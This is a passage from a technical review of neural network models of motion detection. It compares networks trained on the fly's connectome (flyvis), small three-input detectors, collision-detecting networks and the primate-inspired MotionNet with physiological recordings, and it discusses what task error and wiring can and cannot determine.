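Here $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the inputs from left to right. Each filter $f$ consists of 30 numbers that training sets freely, so it can produce a fast or slow response of either sign. A partner unit $u^{-}$ uses the same filters with $s_1$ and $s_3$ exchanged, which makes it a mirror image. The network has two such pairs, A and B, and its velocity estimate is

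$$R = a_A\,(u_A^{+} - u_A^{-}) + a_B\,(u_B^{+} - u_B^{-})$$

Two other versions used more complex units. The two-stage unit also sets negative values in each filtered input to zero before adding the inputs. The synaptic unit treats these inputs as conductances, which measure how easily current flows through a neuron's membrane. It divides their weighted sum by one plus their total, which approximates how synapses set a neuron's voltage.

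The researchers added two kinds of noise during training. Front-end noise was a random number added to each input. Back-end noise multiplied each unit's output by a random factor with a mean of 1. If the back-end noise had been additive, the network could have made it negligible by making the outputs very large and scaling them down afterwards.

For every design, Mano and colleagues trained 50 networks from different random starting points and analysed the nine most accurate. They switched the noise off when comparing the networks with flies, because physiologists usually use bright stimuli and average over repeated trials. The results below are for networks trained with high noise.

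| Property of the fly's cells | Simplest unit | Two-stage unit | Synaptic unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast centre, slow flanks of opposite sign | yes | yes | yes |
| Separate light-edge and dark-edge detectors | yes | yes, most selective | yes |
| Responses to stationary edges | yes | yes | yes |
| Opponent suppression | no | yes | yes |
| Rarely active together | yes | yes, more so | yes, most of all |

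The arrangement of the three inputs is enough to make even the simplest unit selective for direction. Suppose a bright spot moves one position per time step. The central signal arrives without delay and has a weight of +1, the signals from inputs 1 and 3 arrive one step late with weights of +1 and −1, and $b$ is −1. If the spot comes from input 1, the delayed signal arrives just as the spot reaches the centre, and the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If it comes from input 3, the total at that moment is −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, so the unit outputs zero. In both cases, the output is zero at all other times.

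The simplest unit cannot show opponent suppression, whatever its filters. After filtering, a grating that drifts opposite to the unit's preferred direction adds a signal that swings equally far above and below zero. The unit sets negative totals to zero, so this signal cannot lower its average output. If the original total is 1 and the added signal alternates between +2 and −2, the new total alternates between 3 and −1. The output then alternates between 3 and 0, and its average rises from 1 to 1.5. The more elaborate units can show opponent suppression because they process the inputs nonlinearly before adding them.

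All three versions also differed from the fly in the filter for the third input, which began with a small response opposite in sign to the long, delayed response that followed. Physiologists have not seen this reversal in calcium recordings from the fly's input neurons or in voltage recordings from T4 and T5. The reversal was minor, since the later part of the filter outweighed it by a factor of 10 to 15. The trained filters were also faster than the measured ones, perhaps because calcium indicators make neural signals look slower than they are.

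The close match in tuning does not resolve the disagreement between Haag's and Gruntman's groups. The simplest unit only adds its inputs and sets negative totals to zero, while the synaptic unit divides, yet both reproduced four of the properties. These results therefore do not show which operation T4 cells use. Even if T4 cells do multiply or divide, the match would not show that a network unit does the same.

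### What training added, and why noise mattered

The researchers supplied the three inputs, the two pairs of units and the final subtraction, all modelled on the fly's visual system. Training produced the speeds and signs of the filters and made one pair respond to light edges and the other to dark edges. The pairs could instead have specialised in fast and slow motion.

Mano and colleagues also built in the mirror symmetry, then tested whether this was necessary. When they instead trained four independent units with 12 separate filters, the best networks always contained two mirror-image pairs whose outputs were subtracted. This result reflects the training data, which included a reversed copy of every sequence. The natural world has a similar balance between left and right.

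Training the simplest network to report only direction, not speed, changed its solution little. The network also split into light-edge and dark-edge detectors when gratings, which have no asymmetry between light and dark, replaced the photographs. The split therefore does not depend on the unequal distribution of light and dark in natural scenes, although Fitzgerald and Clark had found that separate channels can use this inequality to improve accuracy.

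A more likely reason is that a unit which cuts off negative totals misses about half of all edges. When Mano and colleagues varied the number of pairs from one to five, adding the second pair improved the network by far the most. With little noise in training, it more than doubled the share of variance in speed that the network could explain. If extra neurons are a disadvantage, this may be why flies have two types of motion detector rather than one or three. But the researchers chose to use two pairs, so the network is better evidence for how to divide the work between two detectors than for why there should be two.

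Noise during training had the largest effect. With little back-end noise, each unit responded strongly to light edges moving one way and dark edges moving the other way, unlike a T4 or T5 cell. The subtraction then removed almost everything except a small difference due to direction.

With more noise, subtracting two large, similar outputs no longer works. If the two units in a pair output 10.5 and 10, and each output varies randomly by 10%, the difference of 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 1.45. Outputs of 0.5 and 0 give the same difference with a standard deviation of only 0.05. Back-end noise therefore favoured units that were already selective before the subtraction, and these were also less likely to be active together. Front-end noise lengthened the filters, because averaging over time reduces random fluctuations in the input.

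Flies may not have as much noise as the networks that matched them best, in which the random factor's standard deviation was as large as its mean. Mano and colleagues cite voltage recordings from T4 and T5 in which the response to a strong stimulus was about ten times the variation between trials. The variation between cells was larger, about half the size of the response, and transmission at synapses may add more. But the researchers could adjust the networks' noise level, and nobody has yet measured all the noise that enters between these cells and the subtraction.

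Their network also leaves out much of the real circuit, including feedback, sideways connections and adaptation to changing light. Larger networks based on the fly's connectome include many more of its connections.

### A three-input detector without velocity labels

Mano and colleagues limited each unit to three inputs, and the training program told the networks the correct velocity. Bahroun, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2021), in *A Similarity-preserving Neural Network Trained on Transformed Images*, arrived at a similar detector without labels. Their network receives pairs of consecutive video frames. From each pair it calculates a list of products, $\chi_t$, in which the change in brightness at one pixel multiplies the brightness of another. Training adjusts the outputs $\Theta_t$ to minimise

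$$\sum_{t,\,t'} \big(\chi_t\cdot\chi_{t'} - \Theta_t\cdot\Theta_{t'}\big)^2$$

so that moments with similar products produce similar outputs. The connections change according to the activity at their two ends, with no error signal from elsewhere in the network.

The trained network's motion detectors combined at least three neighbouring pixels. A small shift of an image changes each pixel in proportion to the brightness gradient around it, and the simplest way to measure a gradient at pixel 2 is to compare pixels 1 and 3. That gives a motion estimate of

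$$\theta \propto \Delta x_2\,(x_1 - x_3)$$

which combines a rapid signal from the centre with two flanks of opposite sign, as in the fly. It is also the product of a temporal and a spatial derivative, the best estimate when signals are noisy.

This detector has a third input, but it is still closely related to the correlator. Sinha and colleagues show that for short delays, the sum of correlators over a whole row of pixels can be rearranged into exactly this form. In that idealised case, a neuron that added up motion over a wide area would give the same output with either kind of detector, so telling them apart would require recordings from single T4 or T5 cells.

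Bahroun and colleagues built the multiplication into their network, so their results don't explain why the fly combines signals nonlinearly. Their method also doesn't account for the fly's separate processing of light and dark. If brightness is measured relative to the average, an image and its negative give identical products, so the network can't distinguish them.

As with Gabor filters, very different training objectives produced similar arrangements, so the match is weak evidence about which objective shaped the fly's circuit.

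### Two opposite ways to detect a collision

Flies also use signals from T4 and T5 cells to escape from approaching objects. More than 200 neurons called LPLC2 cells together cover the visual field and connect to the giant fibres, which trigger take-off. Each LPLC2 cell has four branches, one for each direction of motion, and each branch extends from the centre in the direction whose signals it receives. The cell therefore responds to edges that spread outwards from the centre of its receptive field, like those of an object on a collision course, and inward motion inhibits it.

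In *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions recover features of visual loom-selective neurons*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to distinguish objects about to hit the fly from near misses, retreating objects and rotation of the whole scene. Each unit covered a circle 60 degrees across and received motion signals in four directions. The researchers calculated these signals with correlators, so the stage that corresponds to T4 and T5 was built in. Training determined where in the circle each direction of motion would excite or inhibit the unit. To reduce the number of weights, the researchers used one symmetrical pattern for all four directions, rotated by 90 degrees from each direction to the next.

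Training a network with a single unit from 200 random starting points gave three kinds of result. In the outward solution, motion away from the centre excited the unit, as it does LPLC2 cells. The inward solution was roughly the reverse. In the third, which occurred in 5 to 15% of runs, all the weights ended close to zero and the unit did nothing useful.

The outward networks also reproduced LPLC2 cells' responses to many stimuli that were not in the training data. The networks' responses tracked the apparent size of an approaching object, as those of many biological collision detectors do, although their only inputs were motion signals. But with one unit, the inward solution detected collisions more accurately than the outward one. With enough units, both solutions were highly accurate. One likely reason is that when an object expands in front of one unit, its edges enter the neighbouring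 units' receptive fields from the side and move towards their centres, so inward motion can also signal an approaching object.

In this case the task and the anatomy together did not determine the mechanism. Someone who knew only that a network had LPLC2-like inputs and detected collisions accurately might assume it worked like the fly's cells and get the direction of motion backwards. Bialek argues that optimisation has little predictive power when many different mechanisms already perform well, and that researchers should look for problems that are hard for the animal.

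Selecting the most accurate networks would not have prevented this mistake. Mano and colleagues kept the best nine of their 50 networks and found that these closely matched the fly. If Zhou and colleagues had applied the same rule to their single-unit networks, they would have kept the inward solutions and discarded the ones that resemble LPLC2 cells.

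## Networks built on the fly's wiring diagram

Zhou and colleagues' collision detectors could learn a mechanism unlike the fly's because their design put few limits on where in the receptive field each signal could excite the unit. Requiring a network to use the fly's own connections removes much of that freedom, so the solutions that work best might also be the fly's. These connections come from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, usually made with an electron microscope.

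Tschopp, Reiser and Turaga (2018), in *A Connectome Based Hexagonal Lattice Convolutional Network Model*, tried an early version of this idea. Their network had 43 types of unit, each representing a type of fly neuron, and its starting weights were proportional to the number of synapses in the connectome. They trained it to track objects in videos, and all four types of T4 unit became direction-selective. Networks with random starting weights could also track objects, but their T4 units did not become selective. The T5 units did not become robustly selective in either case, probably because the map of their inputs was incomplete. Tschopp and colleagues had also added an extra delay to T4's inhibitory inputs because recordings suggested one, so part of the motion detector's timing was built in.

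### What the connectome fixes and what training sets

Training also sets the timing in the larger model now known as flyvis, which Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) describe in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. The model has 45,669 units, each representing one neuron, and 1,513,231 connections. The units belong to 64 cell types and fill 721 columns, close to the number of lenses in a fruit fly's eye. The researchers combined partial data from two electron microscope reconstructions and repeated the resulting pattern of connections in every column.

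The voltage $V_i$ of each unit follows the equation

$$\tau_i\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + e_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\sigma_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,\max(0,V_j)$$

The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the unit responds, and $V_i^{\text{rest}}$ is its voltage when it has no input. The light signal $e_i$ is zero for every unit except the photoreceptors. In the sum over incoming connections, $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses, $\sigma_{ij}$ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of a single synapse. All units of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and all connections between the same two types share a sign and a strength per synapse.

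| Quantity | Number of values | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse counts | 2,355 | connectome, fixed |
| Signs | 604 | mostly from the genes each cell type expresses, fixed |
| Strength per synapse | 604 | training |
| Time constants | 65 | training |
| Resting voltages | 65 | training |

The last three rows add up to 734 free parameters. There are 65 time constants for 64 types because one very large cell, CT1, counts twice. Every synapse from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell has the same strength, so a connection with ten of them is exactly twice as strong as one with five. Training determines whether five synapses from an Mi1 cell are stronger than five from a Tm3 cell, another of T4's inputs.

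With no restrictions on its connections, a network of this size would have about 2.2 billion parameters. Using the same connections in every column reduces the number to about 3 million. Allowing only the known connections between cell types, over a limited distance, reduces it to 55,185. Making connection strength proportional to synapse count reduces it further, to 734.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained flyvis to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction of motion at every point in the image. They used 23 sequences from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion is available. A small convolutional network, the decoder, computes the estimate from the activity of 34 of the cell types. The decoder receives only the activity at one moment, so any comparison of earlier and later images has to happen in the simulated fly circuit. But the decoder has about 7,400 parameters,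 ten times as many as the circuit.

The connectome and the task might not determine the 734 parameters uniquely, so the researchers trained 50 models. All 50 started from the same parameter values but ended with different ones, and their accuracy varied a little. Much of the analysis focused on the ten models with the lowest error.

### What the models got right, and which constraints mattered

For 32 of the cell types, physiologists already knew whether the neuron responds more strongly to light or dark flashes. The ensemble's median response had the correct preference for all 32, and the most accurate single model was correct for 30. T4 units became selective for moving light edges and T5 units for moving dark edges, while their input units did not become direction-selective. All of this agrees with recordings from flies, although the researchers had not fitted the model to any recordings.

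Training contributed little to the networks' accuracy on light and dark preferences. As a control, Lappalainen and colleagues gave 50 networks the real connections but random time constants, resting voltages and synapse strengths, and trained only the decoder. These networks also predicted light and dark preferences accurately, but predicted direction selectivity and preferred directions poorly. Their accuracy on light and dark makes sense because each inhibitory connection on the main path from the photoreceptors to a cell reverses the cell's preference, and both kinds of network had the correct connection signs.

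Other controls withheld part of the wiring and let training fill it in:

- Networks that had only the connections between cell types, without the connections between individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly.
- Networks with the correct signs predicted light and dark preferences accurately even when other details were missing.
- Networks with the cell-to-cell connections but no synapse counts predicted which cells are direction-selective, but not which directions they prefer.

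Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type, and the four T5 subtypes into another, did not make the network's predictions worse. The subtypes' different preferred directions can therefore come from their different wiring, without separate time constants or synapse strengths. When the researchers instead treated all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another, the predictions became as poor as with random parameters.

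The choice of task seems to matter less than these controls might suggest. Nishiura (2025) trained a network with the fly's connections to predict its future input, without motion labels, and partly reproduced the direction selectivity of T4 and T5. *Training the Drosophila connectome as an autoencoder* (2025) used a different objective, also without motion labels, and reports direction-selective T4 units whose preferred directions differed from the fly's.

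### Low error does not reliably select the fly's solution

Lappalainen and colleagues found that models with lower task error also had more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs (a correlation of 0.60). They suggested using task error to rank models by how likely they are to predict neural activity correctly.

They then sorted the 50 models by how one subtype, T4c, responded to film clips. T4c cells prefer upward motion in the fly, but the models fell into three clusters. The error in the table is the average distance between the estimated and true motion vectors.

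| Preferred direction of T4c units | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Upward, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Downward | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The correct cluster has the lowest error, but only by a small margin. According to *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026), estimating zero motion everywhere, which requires no information, gives an error of 5.77. The best cluster improves on this by about 0.47, and the difference between upward and downward models is 4% of that improvement.

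The two clusters also differ in mechanism. Mi4 and Mi9 cells inhibit T4 cells from opposite sides. In the fly, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to dark, and the upward models reproduced this. In the downward models, these preferences were reversed, so a moving light edge triggered inhibition from the wrong side. Both kinds of model have the fly's connections and estimate motion about equally well.

These differences in error are so small that retraining the networks may change the ranking. Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, retrained the ensembles under nominally identical conditions. Task performance stayed similar, but the clusters with the lowest error did not reliably have the tuning that physiologists have measured, and small changes in the performance measure could reorder the clusters.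 They concluded that task error alone cannot identify the mechanism.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured the preferred directions of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in each of the 50 released models. Only 190 of the 400 directions were within 45 degrees of the fly's, compared with about 100 expected by chance. In the ten models with the lowest recorded error, 51 of 80 were within 45 degrees. Choosing a model with low error therefore improves the odds that it is fly-like, but many of its preferred directions would still be wrong.

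### Real wiring against rearranged wiring

Lappalainen and colleagues' controls show that detailed wiring improves the match with recordings, but not that the fly's particular wiring is better for detecting motion than other wiring with similar statistics. A referee raised this in the study's published *Peer Review File*, asking how an artificial network with the same sparseness and gross connectivity would perform.

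*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) made such a comparison with the flyvis software. The task was to report the direction of a moving edge, and the controls became stricter in stages. In the first stage, the control network had random connections, and both networks started with parameters from a model trained on the real wiring. The real wiring appeared much better, but the comparison was unfair because the starting parameters were adapted to it. In the second stage, both networks started from fresh parameters. In the third, the control also kept each unit's number of incoming and outgoing connections.

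| Starting parameters | Control wiring | Extra error of the control | Extra activity of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on real wiring | random | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| Fresh | random | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Fresh | random, same number of connections per unit | 0.0003 | −0.011 |

These differences were measured after five training steps. The accuracy advantage disappeared with fresh parameters, and the activity advantage disappeared with the stricter wiring control. Five rewired networks, each trained from three random starting points, gave much the same result.

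This preprint is good evidence that the first comparison was misleading, but weak evidence that wiring makes no difference. Dhiman trained the networks for at most ten steps, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues trained theirs for about 250,000, so Dhiman's networks may not have learned anything yet. The target was a vector of length 1. If the error is averaged over the vector's two components, as is common in such software, a decoder that always outputs zero would have an error of 0.5. The networks that started fresh had an error of about 0.52.

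The stricter control also left at least two-thirds of the wiring intact, because Dhiman rewired the network with 250,000 swaps, each exchanging the targets of two of the 1.5 million connections. Dhiman compared error and activity but not tuning, so the result does not contradict Lappalainen and colleagues' finding that detailed wiring helps to predict the tuning of T4 and T5.

Short training can also make rearranged wiring look worse than it is. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* includes a mirrored version of flyvis as a control. With unchanged parameters, the mirrored network does the same computation as the original rotated by 180 degrees, so some setting of its parameters must make it as accurate as the real network is on upside-down film clips. Yet after 2,000 steps of retraining, its error was 5.71, hardly better than the 5.77 for an estimate of zero motion. A version with shuffled spatial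 offsets between connected cells did better, at 5.50.

Whether a control network is a fair comparison also depends on how much wiring a brain can support. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compares the fly's connectome with several kinds of randomised network on visual tasks such as telling colours apart. Random networks with many long connections were more accurate than the real wiring, because signals could reach more neurons in fewer steps. Random networks that kept the fly's distribution of connection lengths were slightly but consistently less accurate than the real wiring. The fly's wiring may therefore be good for its length without being the best for the task.

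The accuracy of the wiring diagram also matters. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) examines nine versions of the circuit that a fly uses to keep track of its heading: reconstructions from four flies, plus five variants of one of them that differed only in how researchers had processed the data. It reports that parameters trained on one version did not work on any other, even for the same fly. Refitting 30 parameters repaired some of the differences. The same problem may not affect flyvis, which covers a different circuit, but its parameters were also fitted to one particular reconstruction.

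### Silencing the motion pathway

Experiments on the fly suggest two tests of a network with the same connections. Leonhardt and colleagues showed by silencing T4 and T5 that flies need these cells to respond to reverse-phi, so silencing the corresponding units should disrupt the network's motion estimates. If the standard account of the motion pathway is complete, the cells in that pathway should be enough to make T4 and T5 selective for direction.

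Dhawan ran both tests on all 50 released models. In the first, Dhawan showed each model eight drifting gratings and counted how many of the eight motion estimates kept roughly their original direction and size after the outputs of T4 and T5 were removed. At most two did in 40 of the models, three or four did in another eight, and six did in each of the remaining two.

This agrees with the fly in most cases, but the test has a flaw that is hard to avoid. Silencing T4 and T5 removes part of the decoder's input as well as part of the circuit, because they make up eight of the 34 cell types the decoder reads. A model that computed the same motion signal elsewhere might still fail because the decoder had learned to rely on T4 and T5.

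In the second test, which did not involve the decoder, Dhawan kept the 32 cell types of the standard anatomical pathway, from the photoreceptors to T4 and T5, and silenced nearly everything else. A subtype passed if it kept at least half of its direction selectivity and a preferred direction within 45 degrees of the original. Dhawan compared each subtype with its tuning in the intact model, even where that differed from the fly's.

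Dhawan had predicted that at least six of the eight subtypes would pass in seven of the ten best models. At least six passed in only one of those ten, and in four of all 50 models. The anatomical pathway still did far better than chance. None of 1,000 random sets of the same size kept the tuning of more than one subtype, though these sets also included the photoreceptors, the layer after them, and T4 and T5.

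The other cells may not help to detect motion. Training set every resting voltage while all the cells were active, so silencing half of the cell types can push the remaining units above or below their threshold for transmitting a signal, and the selectivity may disappear for that reason alone. But an explanation of these models that mentions only the standard pathway is still incomplete, because the pathway usually stops working without the other cells.

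To find out which cells were enough, Dhawan started with the photoreceptors, the layer after them, and T4 and T5, then added cell types one at a time, choosing the type that helped most each time. In half of the models, adding 15 types or fewer restored the tuning of at least six subtypes, with a median of seven additions. Mi1, one of T4's main inputs in the fly, was in all 25 successful sets. TmY15, which is not part of the standard pathway, was in 23, Mi4 was in 17, and Mi9 was in 16. The rest of each set varied from model to model.

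Even these successes were partly due to a lenient criterion, which set no upper limit on response strength. Dhawan rechecked six of the successful sets, also requiring the difference between responses to preferred and opposite motion to stay between half and twice its original size, and only two still passed.

The size of a circuit also depended heavily on how Dhawan removed connections. Dhawan ranked the 604 classes of connection between cell types by how much removing each one affected the motion estimate. When only the highest-ranked classes were kept and the others were set to zero, it took a median of 320 classes to reproduce the estimates for at least six of the eight gratings.

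Another method produced misleadingly small circuits of only four or five connections. It replaced the signal of each removed connection with that connection's average during the same film clip, rather than with zero. Of the 16 small circuits that Dhawan found this way, 13 could not have processed the image, because they had no path from the photoreceptors to the decoder. The average signals differed from clip to clip, and the decoder could identify the grating's direction from those differences alone.

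### Illusions as a test of the mechanism

Dhawan also tested the models on a version of Leonhardt and colleagues' reverse-phi stimulus, in which alternate stripes stay grey and the others switch between light and dark at every step. When the pattern repeated every 30 degrees, 46 of 50 models signalled motion in the opposite direction at 98.6 degrees per second, but only 25 did at 65.7 degrees per second. Dhawan could not explain the difference. When the pattern repeated every 90 degrees, 37 models reversed at 65.7 degrees per second but only three did at 197.2. Flies' reversed responses also disappear at high speeds.

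Ordinary convolutional networks trained on the same film, without any fly anatomy, also reversed. All ten small and medium-sized networks did so for the 90-degree pattern at 65.7 degrees per second. The stimulus helps explain this, because swapping light and dark in a regular striped pattern has the same effect as shifting it by half a cycle. If the pattern repeats every 30 degrees, stepping it forwards 3.9 degrees and swapping light and dark looks the same as stepping it backwards 11.1 degrees. Apart from a flicker of the whole screen, Dhawan's stimulus contains just this backward motion, and any system that detects motion energy can respond to it.

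The models did not reproduce the fly's response to a second illusion. Flies turn when they look at a stationary pattern whose brightness repeatedly rises gradually and then drops sharply across its width. Silencing T4 and T5 greatly weakens this response. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would signal motion in the fly's direction and change direction when the pattern was reversed. Three models passed for each version of the pattern, and none passed for both. The convolutional networks also failed.

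The models' failure to reproduce the illusion is more informative than their success with reverse-phi, because it shows that they lack something that produces the illusion in the fly. But Dhawan could not match the brightness of the fly experiment exactly and did not simulate eye movements. Training may also have suppressed the illusion, because any motion the model detects in a stationary part of a film clip counts as an error.

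The preprint's comparison of flyvis with the convolutional networks has other limits. The models differ in feedback connections, decoders and length of training as well as in wiring, so differences between them need not come from the connectome. The surviving records of the released models also don't establish which film clips Lappalainen and colleagues used for training. The most likely reconstruction of that training set overlaps with 11 of Dhawan's 16 evaluation clips. The convolutional networks had lower average errors on those clips even though they had never trained on them.

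### Why wiring leaves activity undetermined

A small example shows how two circuits can have the same connections and the same output but different activity inside. Suppose an input $x$ reaches two neurons, P and Q, which both excite an output neuron through ten synapses. The connectome does not reveal how strongly P and Q respond to their input. If their responses are $g_P x$ and $g_Q x$, and each contributes its full response to the output, then

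$$\text{output} = (g_P + g_Q)\,x$$

If the task requires the output to equal $x$, P and Q can each supply any share of it, from none to all, as long as the shares add up to 1. More training on the same task cannot determine the shares, because all of these solutions have zero error, but a single recording can. If P responds with $0.3x$, Q must respond with $0.7x$.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in larger networks with feedback. They used a "teacher" network to represent the brain and a "student" network with exactly the same connections, but the student did not start with the teacher's neuron and synapse properties. Because the researchers built the teacher, they could check every unit in the student against its counterpart, which is impossible with a real brain. They found that the connectome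 often does not determine the activity of a network that performs a particular task, but that recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons could remove the ambiguity.

The flyvis models form three clusters, and knowing that T4c cells prefer upward motion excludes the models with downward or unselective T4c units. The remaining models also have the correct preferences for light and dark in Mi4 and Mi9, although selecting them required no measurements of those cells. Lappalainen and colleagues agreed in their reply to the referees that a connectome and a task are unlikely to identify a unique model in general.

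They found conditions under which the ambiguity should be smaller. They built artificial networks that classified handwritten digits, treated these as brains with known connectomes, and trained copies with the same connections. The median correlation between the activity of corresponding units was 0.85 when only 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. Fewer connections leave fewer unknown strengths, so there are fewer ways to solve the task. When the copies also had noisy estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

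A referee in the *Peer Review File* disputed this interpretation. Units in a densely connected layer have few distinguishing features, and two networks may use the same mechanism with the units in a different order. Comparing the fifth unit of one network with the fifth unit of the other would then give a low correlation even though the mechanism is the same. The low correlation at 80% may therefore exaggerate how much the mechanisms differ. The high correlation with sparse wiring does not have this problem, because a unit's pattern of connections identifies it in a sparse network, and sparse wiring is the relevant case for the fly.

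### Using the model for predictions and for explanations

The disagreement among the 50 models helps researchers decide which experiments to do. A prediction about an unrecorded cell type deserves more confidence when nearly all the models agree on it. When the models form clusters, recording from one cell type can exclude most of the alternatives. Lappalainen and colleagues predict, for example, that TmY3 cells respond selectively to moving light edges. These cells receive no input from other neurons known to be direction-selective, so they might belong to a second motion pathway parallel to T4 and T5. Local wiring alone would not have been enough to identify them, because the researchers estimate that 19 cell types receive the kind of lopsided input from several columns that direction selectivity requires, while the ensemble predicts selectivity in only 12.

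Such a prediction can be tested even if the model doesn't work the way the fly does, but the model explains the fly's circuit only if they share a mechanism. The evidence that they do is less complete. In the cluster with the lowest error, T4 units receive fast excitation and delayed inhibition, with the inhibition coming mostly from Mi4, and motion opposite to their preferred direction suppresses them. The models don't enhance responses to motion in the preferred direction. This agrees with Gruntman and colleagues' voltage recordings, but not with the enhancement that Haag and colleagues saw in calcium signals.

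However, units in flyvis can only add and subtract their inputs. A T4 unit cannot multiply two signals, or divide one by another as a real synapse might, so any enhancement would have to come from nonlinear responses in other cells. This simplification may explain the absence of enhancement, so the model can't settle the disagreement between the two groups. In the model, excitation between neighbouring T4 units with the same preferred direction strengthened their response when a large part of the scene moved together, which suggests a new hypothesis about the fly. Research on T4 has mostly concentrated on input from earlier cells. Recordings from T4 cells with these sideways connections blocked would show whether the fly uses them in the same way.

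## Motion networks built without the fly's anatomy

The networks modelled on the fly started with much of their structure, such as three inputs per unit or a complete connectome. Other researchers have trained motion networks without copying a circuit neuron by neuron, and compared them mainly with the primate visual system. In monkeys, the primary visual cortex (V1) contains direction-selective neurons and sends signals to the middle temporal area (MT), where most neurons respond to motion.

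### Training on sliding photographs

Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, trained a small network called MotionNet to classify velocity. They took 200 greyscale photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes and slid 32-by-32-pixel patches across six frames. The network chose among 64 velocities, one for each combination of eight directions and eight speeds, all equally common in the data.

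The first layer, which Rideaux and Welchman call V1, has 128 filters that each cover 6 by 6 pixels in all six frames, and it sets negative filter outputs to zero. The second layer, which they call MT, has one unit for each of the 64 velocities. The network's answer is the velocity of the most active unit.

MotionNet correctly classified about 80% of new sequences, compared with 1.6% by chance, and about 50% of clips from a film of a drive through a city. Its first-layer filters started as random noise and became Gabor filters that extend over time, similar to receptive fields in V1. As with AlexNet, the designers had chosen the filters' small window.

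The receptive fields of V1 neurons fade with time, so older signals count for less. Rideaux and Welchman (2021) note in a follow-up, *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains*, that their network's filters do not fade, probably because each training sequence moved rigidly at a constant velocity. The filters that Mano and colleagues trained on continually changing velocities did fade. Whether filters fade may therefore depend more on the training data than on anatomy.

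### The aperture problem

A filter that covers only a small part of a moving edge cannot determine the edge's true direction. Sliding the edge along its own length changes nothing inside the window, so the filter can measure only the movement at right angles to the edge. This is the aperture problem. If the image has velocity $\mathbf{v}$, and $\mathbf{n}$ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the edge, the measurable speed is

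$$s = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{n}$$

Suppose an image moves 3 pixels to the right and 4 pixels up in each frame. A small window on a vertical edge shows only the rightward motion, and a small window on a horizontal edge shows only the upward motion. Only one velocity fits both measurements, so a system that combines them can recover the true motion.

Physiologists test for this combination with plaids, which are the sum of two gratings drifting in different directions. V1 neurons respond to the motion of the separate gratings, whereas some MT neurons respond to the motion of the whole pattern. Rideaux and Welchman found the same division between MotionNet's two layers. However, the second layer's result follows almost directly from the training labels, which assigned each unit there one velocity of the whole image.

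The 2021 version, MotionNetxy, removed this requirement. It has a middle layer of 64 units with no assigned velocities, followed by two outputs for horizontal and vertical speed. Some middle units responded to whole plaids and others to the separate gratings, which matches MT more closely than the original network's uniform preference for whole patterns. Rideaux and Welchman suggest that the mixture improves accuracy, because units that respond to separate gratings were more sharply tuned when only one grating was present.

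This explanation has a problem because, according to the published equations, the middle and output layers only add up weighted inputs. Mixing the middle units' responses and undoing the mixture in the output weights would not change any velocity estimate. Accuracy alone can't favour one set of middle units over another, so the realistic mixture may come from how training happened to proceed.

The wiring between the layers also differed from the usual account of the brain. In a popular model, an MT neuron receives its strongest excitation from V1 neurons that prefer the same direction. In MotionNet, the average connection was inhibitory, and a first-layer unit's preferred direction predicted which output units it suppressed better than which it excited. Rideaux and Welchman offer this as a prediction about the brain. If the popular model is right about the brain, then MotionNet has matching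 tuning but different wiring, and the model would not correctly explain the network.

### Biases that come from still images

More neurons in mouse V1 prefer horizontal or vertical motion than diagonal motion. MotionNet developed the same bias even though all eight directions were equally common in its training, so the bias in mice may not come from seeing more movement in those directions.

Rideaux and Welchman suspected that the cause was the many horizontal and vertical edges in photographs. They tested this by training new networks, ten on each set of images:

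| Training images | Directions that most first-layer units preferred |
|---|---|
| Photographs | horizontal and vertical |
| Photographs rotated by 45° | diagonal |
| Random round dots | no preference |
| Dots stretched horizontally or vertically | horizontal and vertical |
| Dots stretched diagonally | diagonal |

These controls are good evidence about the network, because only the images changed. They show that the structure of still images is enough to produce the bias in an animal, but they don't rule out that the movements the animal sees also contribute.

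MotionNet also reproduced several human errors. When diagonal stripes slide sideways behind a tall, narrow window, as on a barber's pole, people see them move upwards, and the network's output also indicated upward motion. People also judge a faint grating to be slower than a strong one moving at the same speed. The usual explanation is that the brain, like Potters and Bialek's ideal estimator, expects slow movement and relies on this expectation when the signal is poor. MotionNet made the same error, although slow and fast speeds were equally common in its training data.

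The network's error comes from its offsets, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted inputs. Lowering the contrast shrinks the inputs but leaves the offsets unchanged. In a simplified case, a unit for fast motion has a total of $10c$ and a unit for slow motion has a total of $8c + 1$, where $c$ is the contrast. The fast unit has the larger total at full contrast, 10 to 9, but the slow unit has the larger total at a contrast of 0.1, 1.8 to 1.

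Training gave the slow units larger offsets because low contrast in moving photographs is weak evidence of slow movement. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a slowly moving patch varies little over six frames, while a fast one takes in more of the scene and varies more. The correlation between speed and contrast was only 0.19, but reversing it in the training images made the network judge faint gratings to be faster. The bias towards slow speeds remained whether networks were trained with more slow sequences or more fast ones.

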